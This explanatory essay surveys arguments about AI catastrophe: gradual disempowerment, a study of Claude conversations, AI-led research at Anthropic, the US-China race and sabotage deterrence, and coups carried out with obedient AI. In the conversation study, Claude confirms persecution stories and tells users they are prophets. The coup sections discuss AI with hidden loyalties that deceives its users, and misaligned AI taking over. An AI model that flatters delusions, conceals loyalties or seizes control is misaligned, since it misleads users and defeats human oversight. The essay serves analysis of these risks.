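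"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that competition displaces those who hold back from relying on AI. Suppose a shipping company's AI warns the directors that if they let it take over planning, nobody at the company will know how to run the business in ten years. The directors believe the warning, but they also know that a rival has already handed over its planning and can charge 15% less. If they refuse to follow, their customers will leave and the rival will end up with the whole market. Countries face similar pressure. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

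A binding rule can change what each person gains by acting alone, which a warning cannot do. For example, countries around the world stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, although lead was a cheap way to improve the fuel. Kulveit and colleagues think rules against replacing people would be harder to maintain because they would mean giving up much more value, which increases the reward for evading them.

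AI advisers that faithfully serve whoever they work for will help a citizen protect her influence, but they will also help a company lobby for the right to replace her. The richer side can probably afford more and better advice. Aligned AI would do most to prevent disempowerment if it became good at helping people reach enforceable agreements before it became good at doing their jobs, but companies currently have much more reason to pay for AI that can do the jobs.

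### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. The evidence so far is narrower. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of individual users, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

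The team counted a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person held false beliefs about it, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their own values. Losing a skill is not enough, since someone who uses satellite navigation instead of the stars still gets where they want to go.

To protect privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The team checked these ratings against human judgements, and over 95% were within one step. With only four steps, that is a lenient test, so some caution is warranted about the exact frequencies.

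Conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. Typically, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or told users that they were prophets. Severe cases of the other two kinds, in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions, were even rarer. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and apparently sent them unchanged.

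The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action against their values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group regretted messages that Claude had drafted, and one complaint was "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot.

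Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at the low rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

None of this comes close to showing an irreversible loss of human influence. Someone who sends a bad message can apologise and stop asking Claude for help, and the study looked at individual conversations in one product over one week. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that result comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study describes the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent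 and more structural than anything it measured.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which bears on how a gradual loss of human influence might start. A company that trains its models on users' approval could unintentionally make such conversations more common, and a more careful competitor might have less satisfied customers.

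### Evidence from jobs

If the argument is right, some of the earliest effects should appear in the labour market. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown report that the country had about 31.9 million such jobs, about 4.5% below the expected 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

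The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. Entry-level jobs seem particularly affected. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This resembles the disinvestment in people that Kulveit and colleagues predict, since companies that hire no junior staff will later have fewer experienced staff to promote.

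It also matters for Jedlička's argument. When a factory dismisses a thousand workers on one day, they share a grievance and can gather at the factory gate. But a thousand graduates who never get an interview may not know about each other, and each may blame bad luck.

But the estimate depends on extending an old trend, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI caused the whole gap, employers could start hiring again. The figures also cover only one group of occupations, while total employment has grown. A country can lose 1.5 million office jobs and still depend on its workers for nearly all its tax revenue, and then its government has almost as much reason to listen to them as before.

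### Evidence from AI research itself

AI companies have handed over more of their own work to AI than most. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that AI companies could publish about themselves, including the share of their research that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

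The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated the number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages and documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

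If the estimate is roughly right, a company went from leading almost all of its own research to leaving about a quarter of it to AI within six months, so "gradual" may be a misleading word. Humans also supervise only a small part of what AI does. According to IT之家, Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity each week and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 26% figure. Claude models did the rating, so any tendency to overstate or understate Claude's role would affect the whole result. Outsiders also cannot easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

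The share of tasks that AI leads also differs from the share of important decisions it makes. An architect who delegates nine-tenths of the drawings can still decide what to build. Anthropic's staff choose the company's research aims and could take work back from Claude. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down. The figures don't measure how far the company would fall behind if it took the work back alone. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that disadvantage determines whether the handover is reversible in practice, and it probably grows as Claude takes on more of the research.

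## Geopolitical rivalry: "Superintelligence Strategy" and the race with China

A government can stop companies from racing each other by passing a law that binds them all, but no authority can do the same for governments. If the United States and China each believe that advanced AI will let one dominate the other, neither can rely on a court to make its rival keep a promise to develop it slowly.

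*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will threaten or attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence, and sets out a detailed plan to turn those threats into a stable form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, when the paper came out in March 2025.

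### The wrong winner and the race itself

Some people who worry about rivalry fear that the wrong state will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and that the United States should therefore compete fiercely to stay ahead of China. He thought a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

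Others fear the race itself, whoever wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. It also argues that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. For the plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want a safety regime once it had won.

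A race could lead to war in several ways. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to software. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to the tension there.

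Goldstein's bargaining model, described above for humans and AIs, also applies to two states, since a state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight now. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

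A race could also make governments reckless about safety. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The answers to the five questions depend on which of these dangers we consider. If the wrong state wins, a government holds the power, and AI that obeys it perfectly makes matters worse. Frightened leaders with obedient weapons are also enough to start a war. The AI's own goals matter only if haste leads to a loss of control, and in that case better alignment would prevent the catastrophe. A state could dominate the world with thousands of separate research and weapons systems, without a single unified agent. The decisive period might last only months, and the outcome would become irreversible once nobody could resist the leading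 state or its AI.

Not all of these outcomes are clearly existential. Survivors might recover from a nuclear war, so the long-run case for this framing depends mostly on lasting domination by one government and on loss of control.

### What would make a lead decisive

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe a decisive strategic advantage as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. This is a much larger lead than just having better weapons, which countries often have without being able to dictate to their rivals.

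Even then, winning might do the victor considerable harm. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state get its way with negligible harm to itself. With a merely decisive advantage, the United States might leave China alone because a confrontation would interrupt trade, or because a few surviving missiles could still reach American cities. But China could hardly count on such restraint, because a promise made before one side gains the advantage is very hard to enforce afterwards.

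By most estimates, the leading American and Chinese developers are only months apart, which seems too small a gap for domination. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a small lead could be enough if it led to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely and each generation builds the next.

Suppose the United States automates AI research six months before China does, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time China automates its own, the United States has made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. China is still six months behind, but the gap in what the two countries' AI can do is ten times as large. The factor of ten is only an illustration. The gap would be much smaller if the acceleration soon ended, for instance because experiments needed more chips.

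China might also close the gap by stealing a copy of the winning model. Wildeford and Delaney judged in April 2025 that China could very probably steal a model if it wanted to. But a stolen model needs chips to run on, and Delaney notes that China has fewer of them, so it might not keep up even with the same software.

Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would need to stop it from retaliating, for example by finding all its submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that intercepts every missile. James Fearon, a theorist of war, has argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Delaney adds that countries can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads.

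A commentary by LawAI, an institute that studies AI and law, weakens the case for racing whether or not nuclear deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that if deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". It also argues that if deterrence does not survive, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back, which endangers everyone whoever wins. The first half of this argument may be a little too reassuring, because a country that could not safely attack its rivals might still become so rich that they depended on it. But the argument does show that speed alone does not make a country secure.

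### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between states that can each destroy the other. The proposal starts with a state nearing superintelligence, probably by handing its AI research over to AI.

A state's rivals have two reasons to fear its AI. If the state keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, they may die in the resulting accident. A promise to use the AI peacefully would help with neither problem. Even allies would have reason to worry about an accident.

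The rivals can respond because advanced AI is fairly easy to attack. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and their best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind.

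So the rivals threaten sabotage. They might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and then strike the data centres or the power stations that supply them. The top rung of this "escalation ladder" is attacking targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects to lose its project to sabotage has less reason to start a recursion, and its rivals hold back too because their projects are equally exposed.

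The threat also gives each side some leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope a standoff based on spying and sabotage would gradually turn into one based on verified agreements. They expect the standoff to hold for some years rather than indefinitely.

Despite its name, MAIM works rather differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The deterrent is the risk of losing the project, so it works even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. Each country must therefore leave its most valuable technology open to attack, since protecting it too well would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

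### Would the threat work?

Deterrence fails if nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide their work by spreading it across many small data centres or putting it underground. Even if a rival could see every building, it might misjudge what the AI inside could do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circular step in the proposal: states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when the threat should apply.

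Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI, and that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence against the charge that their plan creates the danger, but a weaker answer to the charge that the plan won't work.

Red lines are also harder to set for AI research than for a missile launch, because a launch is a distinct event and research can become automated gradually. Hendrycks suggests a red line of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, which shows how far a company can move towards such a line without clearly crossing it. It is hard to say whether Beijing should act when 50% of the research is automated, when 90% is, or only when no human checks the work.

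AI researchers also disagree about red lines. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to mark. For example, a limit on computing power is easy to check, but a new method could start recursive self-improvement without exceeding it.

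In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. States can also make their limits clearer through talks, or through small acts of sabotage that serve as warnings. These are reasonable points, but a company that automates another 5% of its research may have no idea that it has crossed a foreign government's limit, whereas someone who attacks a power grid at least knows that they are attacking it.

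The attacks might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore an earlier copy if somebody corrupts the model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them down. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well try.

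Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself. A government that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

The most serious objection is that an attack could lead to nuclear war. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Protecting data centres could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that once AI projects can withstand cyberattacks and other quiet sabotage, the only threat left is a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that their escalation ladder gives both sides time to stop. It is hard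 to predict whether leaders would use that time well, because no nuclear power has ever bombed another's data centres.

Delaney has tried to quantify the dispute. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. By these estimates, the chance of all three is about 25%.

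That figure could be too low, because perfect deterrence would involve no attacks. If American leaders expected to back down in the end, they might never start racing. The figure could also be too high as a measure of safety, since a six-month delay is much less than the years of stability that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and rivals would have more time to respond, but the world would give up much of the good that more advanced AI could do.

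### A race between two states

Whether a state should race depends heavily on how likely it thinks people are to lose control of the AI. A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two states each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race and keep control, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average. But if either state races, there is a probability p that people lose control of the AI, in which case each state loses 100.

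For a state that races alone, the expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 = 10 − 110p

This is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows one case on either side of that threshold.

| Expected payoff to a state (invented figures) | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −12 |
| It holds back and the other races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

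When p is 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AIs.

When p is 20%, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because 0 is better than −12, and race if it expects its rival to race, because −20 is better than −28. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each state thinks the chance that the other will race is below 60%. If p were 10%, each would have to think that chance was below 10%. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to maintain, provided that both governments believe in the danger.

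*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) uses a similar two-player game. According to Tan's summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan is much less hopeful, because he starts with a race that is already under way. If a rival is racing anyway, the disaster may strike whether or not a state joins in, so its size doesn't affect the decision. In the game above, too, joining the race changes the result only if people keep control, in which case the state gets 0 on average instead of −10. It should therefore race at any p below 100%, even if the payoff from disaster were −1,000 instead of −100. Tan concludes that even alarming accidents would not stop such a race. His remedies are to make developers liable for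 unsafe AI and to share the winnings, so that coming second is less frightening.

This conclusion holds only if a second racer adds no danger. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research, which suggests that it adds some. If the risk of losing control is 20% with one racer and 30% with two, joining the race is worth −30, while holding back is still worth −28. A state that believed this would hold back even if its rival was racing.

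But the two governments may disagree about p, in which case the more confident one in effect decides whether both race. If Washington puts p at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%, Washington will race regardless, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too.

The 9% threshold also depends on the size of the prize. If winning were worth 50 instead of 10, a state would race alone at any risk up to 33%, the kind of gamble Hendrycks and colleagues fear officials might take. But for any given prize, the case for racing depends on beliefs about how controllable the AI will be. Two advisers could agree on China's intentions and still disagree about racing because one puts p at 2% and the other at 30%.

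The game can also include sabotage. With p at 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5. If a successful attack only stops the project, the racer gets 0, which is no worse than holding back, so the threat does not deter it. Rehman and colleagues raise this objection. If the attack also destroys equipment worth 5, the threat deters a lone racer once attacks succeed more than about 47% of the time. Deterrence therefore requires sabotage that is fairly reliable and damaging, but more damaging sabotage carries a greater risk of escalation.

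### The competition in late 2026

American politicians and executives often talk as though the race has already begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. According to Rendall and colleagues, Donald Trump has since proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States will stay ahead of China, and his administration has cited the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI.

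The government's actions fit this language less well. It has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. A government that really thought the winner would take everything would probably not let its main rival buy them. Rendall and colleagues add that the competition does not yet involve the level of secrecy or technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race.

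The United States has about five times China's share of computing power among the largest AI supercomputers, according to eWeek. This matters for deterrence because a country with much less computing power has less hope of catching up during a recursion, and so has more reason to consider sabotage.

### Is there one race, and does it have a finish line?

Some critics doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, considers the story of a race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation helps China. Arms manufacturers and armed forces have exaggerated foreign threats for similar reasons.

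China's public statements and behaviour give some support to this view, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. But outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a secret programme from the absence of one. The story of a race could also be self-fulfilling, because in the game above, a state that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, even if the belief was false at first.

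The idea of a finish line is also doubtful, because a country that reaches superintelligence a week before its rival may have gained very little. Wildeford and Delaney observe that from 2022 to 2025 the United States kept a modest lead while progress remained fairly steady. In the comments on their article, a defender of MAIM agreed that the gap between countries matters, rather than the level either reaches, and argued that a recursion could make the gap dangerously large.

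If the race has no finish line, trying to finish first makes little sense, and a government might do better to prepare for a long period of uncertainty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster however fast the technology advances. A considerable advantage of this strategy is that it does not depend on guessing correctly who is racing. It would do less to reduce the risk that someone loses control of a superintelligence.

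### Wars outside the great powers

Nearly all of this debate is about the United States and China, but a race between them could turn into a war that starts elsewhere. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang examined whether researchers are right to treat civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought directly between great powers as much less important for catastrophic risk.

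In one of their models, a small war becomes a great-power war if great powers join opposite sides, the fighting between them escalates, and diplomacy fails to calm it. Suppose, with invented figures, that great powers join opposite sides in one small war in five, that one in ten of those escalates, and that diplomacy succeeds nine times in ten. One small war in 500 would then become a great-power war. If AI speeds up decisions so much that diplomacy succeeds only eight times in ten, the risk doubles to one in 250.

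The Cold War superpowers got through many proxy wars without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, and that relied on direct communication and on having hours to make decisions. They worry that automated weapons would shorten that time and that fake material would make it harder to know what was happening. There are also more conflicts in which things could go wrong. In 2024, 61 conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

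Small wars also spread skills. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks had increased before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues note that these conflicts have so far spread human skill, not knowledge of AI. They still think more such conflicts would likely increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI can help attackers plan.

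Kempkey and colleagues are least sure about loss of control. An army that is losing may deploy an AI system before anyone has tested it properly, and a government that has run out of officials may let AI make decisions that people used to make. It is also hard to notice on a battlefield that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. All this assumes that smaller states and armed groups will obtain very capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to predict when.

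The study makes a good case that these conflicts deserve more attention, but it does not estimate the risk of a great-power war, so it gives no basis for comparing the two. Its likelihood judgements also cover only whether a risk would rise, not by how much. In practice, a threat to sabotage a few enormous data centres in America or China would do little to deter a militia that had downloaded a model and was running it on ordinary hardware.

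## People who seize power with obedient AI

A government that wins a race for advanced AI still has to settle who inside it gives the AI its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the danger that a small group, or even one person, will use AI to take over a country, possibly an established democracy. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The authors think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup.

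Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discussed the report in episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025). He ranked the risk just behind AI takeover in importance. Because so few people were working on it, he thought extra work on it would do more good than extra work on AI takeover. Leaders of AI safety organisations have since said in a survey that they want more work on the risk.

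### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Officers seize power abruptly in a military coup, while in an executive coup a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Mature democracies have almost no military coups, but Davidson thinks they are less secure against executive coups and cites Hungary as a recent case of backsliding.

Either kind takes many helpers. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers dread fighting one another and so try to join the side they expect to win. A government that most soldiers dislike can survive as long as each expects the others to defend it. For the same reason, a tenth of an army can sometimes overthrow a government the rest would have preferred to keep.

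People who seize power still need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, so many rulers have divided their forces among rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adds that AI would make the state more capable but leave its leader dependent on AI systems and the companies that supply them.

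If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer have to persuade them. Davidson points out that people who carry out a power grab usually want an ideology or at least an excuse, which limits what a leader can ask of them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that no longer needs most of its citizens. A coup requires much less automation and could happen while most people still have jobs, because the plotters need to replace only the people who could stop them.

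### Three risk factors

The first risk factor is AI loyal to one leader. This could come about openly. Davidson imagines that during a period of tension with China, the United States hurries to automate its armed forces, and the president insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Davidson thinks this would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but its framers did not plan for robot armies, and he is not confident that the text forbids this arrangement.

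AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. Company leaders would need secrecy more than a president would, because they cannot claim a right to the army's obedience. Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the report, describes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* how such a loyalty might spread if the AI systems that had it helped build their successors.

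The last factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A group with much better AI than its opponents would get better advice on strategy and could develop better weapons. AI companies already use some unreleased models, so they would have exclusive access by default, whereas a government would have to intervene in development to get it.

A small lead might be enough to seize power if the growth rate keeps rising, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Suppose two countries follow the same growth curve, one of them a year behind. If both grow at a constant percentage rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. But the ratio rises if an economy's size is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of years until growth would become infinite. (Physical limits would intervene before then.) When T is 10 for the leader, it is 11 for the follower, so the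 leader's economy is 10% larger. When T is 1 for the leader, its economy is twice as large as the follower's, and when T is 0.1, it is eleven times as large.

### Obedience as the source of the danger

A human takeover differs from the other catastrophes mainly on the fourth question, whether the disaster would still happen if every AI did what its operator wanted. It would, because the takeover depends on AI systems obeying the person seizing power. The systems need no goals of their own. They also don't have to form a single agent, since thousands of separate systems can take orders from the same person. The takeover may be sudden or take years, and it becomes irreversible once no one the ruler depends on can refuse to help.

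Research on making AI obey does not remove the danger of a coup, and it could make one more attractive by removing a deterrent. A president who knew that military AI had hidden goals would be unwise to rely on it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, hoped that the risk of hidden goals would also deter company leaders. If they can train a model to conceal its loyalty to them, they should worry that it is also concealing something from them. Filan suggested that someone with a comfortable life would not start a coup that had a one-in-twenty chance of leaving AI in control of the world.

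Davidson argued that the risk of misalignment might not deter a company's leaders from making a model loyal to themselves. They might have good evidence from the company's own tests that the model was safe, and if they had already accepted a 5% risk in order to sell it, making it loyal to them might add little to that risk. He conceded that plotters would have to push their AI into the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, so a real fear of misalignment would hold them back. He also agreed that the risk of a coup would rise if everyone knew that AI was unreliable and researchers then solved the problem.

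Leaving the problem unsolved gives poor protection, though, because plotters may wrongly believe their AI is obedient. A president might take over the country with systems that seemed obedient and later lose it to them. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily have other people keep it under control. If so, much of the risk of human takeover adds to the risk of AI takeover instead of replacing it.

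### What might stop a small group

Whoever chooses the software for a government's robots and ministries has an advantage over people who oppose a coup, even if those opponents have equally capable AI. Davidson argues that a rival company's AI could advise the opponents, but it could not command the government's robots or sign orders on behalf of a ministry. This argument is strong where one person controls the choice of software but weaker where a company attempts the coup, because a company that supplied half the army's systems could be opposed by whoever supplied the other half.

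Dividing the supply of military AI among several companies would be a modern version of dividing the army. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that this helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. For example, three companies might supply a country's military AI while all renting computers from a fourth. Anyone who controlled the fourth company could disable all three suppliers' systems, so the country would be less protected than it seemed.

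Davidson himself raises several practical difficulties for a coup by a company. Today's models are erratic, and a better test invented years later might reveal a hidden loyalty. An automated army would also consist of hundreds of different systems, many of them specialised, and military engineers already worried about Chinese spies would examine the designs. He thinks it may be impossible for one company to control all of this in secret. But these difficulties hardly affect a head of state who openly demands loyalty, so the report's case is much stronger for executive coups than for corporate ones.

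Seizing a government would not by itself ruin humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power amounts to permanent disempowerment only if the means of correcting it fail. Hadshar notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, so even a dictator of the United States would face powerful rivals. To last, a regime would probably need a large lead in AI over other countries as well as control at home.

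Hadshar explains why a regime that seized power with obedient AI might stay in power. It would have little to fear from strikes or uprisings, and it could outlast its founder because AI systems could keep enforcing a dead dictator's wishes. If it ruled the whole world, it would also have no foreign enemies to bring it down. But she accepts that power may stay distributed, for instance if automating AI research gives nobody a lasting lead, or if voters, courts and the press defend their influence in time.

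Formal institutions might survive a seizure of power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote and are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. At first, this would be hard to tell apart from gradual disempowerment, except that particular people would be in charge.

### Safeguards

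Many of the safeguards Hadshar lists aim to recreate the ability to refuse, either in machines or in the institutions around them. Developers could train AI to follow the law and not to help with power grabs, and auditors could look for hidden loyalties. Davidson suggests that companies separate their teams so that the people who shape a model's character cannot also prepare it for the tests. Contracts between governments and AI companies could limit the influence of any one party. Legislatures and auditors could have access to the strongest systems, even those too dangerous for general release, and the law could protect employees who report wrongdoing.

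AI that refuses to join a coup may not be enough to prevent one. Davidson thinks that if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win. The alternative is AI that actively resists unlawful orders, but it would have to judge which side in a crisis is the lawful government. A mistaken or misaligned system could then start a coup itself, believing or pretending that it was preventing one.

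Some measures also protect one institution by strengthening another. Hadshar's example is government oversight of AI companies, which makes a corporate coup harder but may help officials who want to carry out their own. People in authority could also remove a safeguard when it became inconvenient. In autocracies such as China and Russia, the leader already has most of the power that an executive coup is meant to obtain, and Davidson admits that the problem there sometimes feels hopeless to him. Refusing to sell such governments advanced AI might only delay the problem until China developed and sold its own.

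### Would a human ruler be worse than a machine?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson argues that a human dictator might be worse than a misaligned AI, even though the dictator would have human values. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful and honest and can monitor it far more closely than a society monitors its members. The people who seize power are also unlikely to be typical, and they may be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI with merely strange goals would not be.

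Davidson's argument is more complicated because the comparison is between the humans and AIs that would take over, rather than between all humans and all AIs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of possible AI systems have values worth 8 out of 10 and the rest have values worth 0, while 90% of people score 6 and the rest score 2. AI is better on average, at 7.2 against 5.6. But if only the worst tenth of each group seizes power, the human ruler is better, at 2 against 0.

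Davidson replies that whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws and other people's rights than on how good its aims are. Developers might give an AI kind aims but fail to give it that restraint. If half the AIs that took over were like this and scored 8, and the rest averaged 0, the overall average would be 4, and AI would again be the better ruler.

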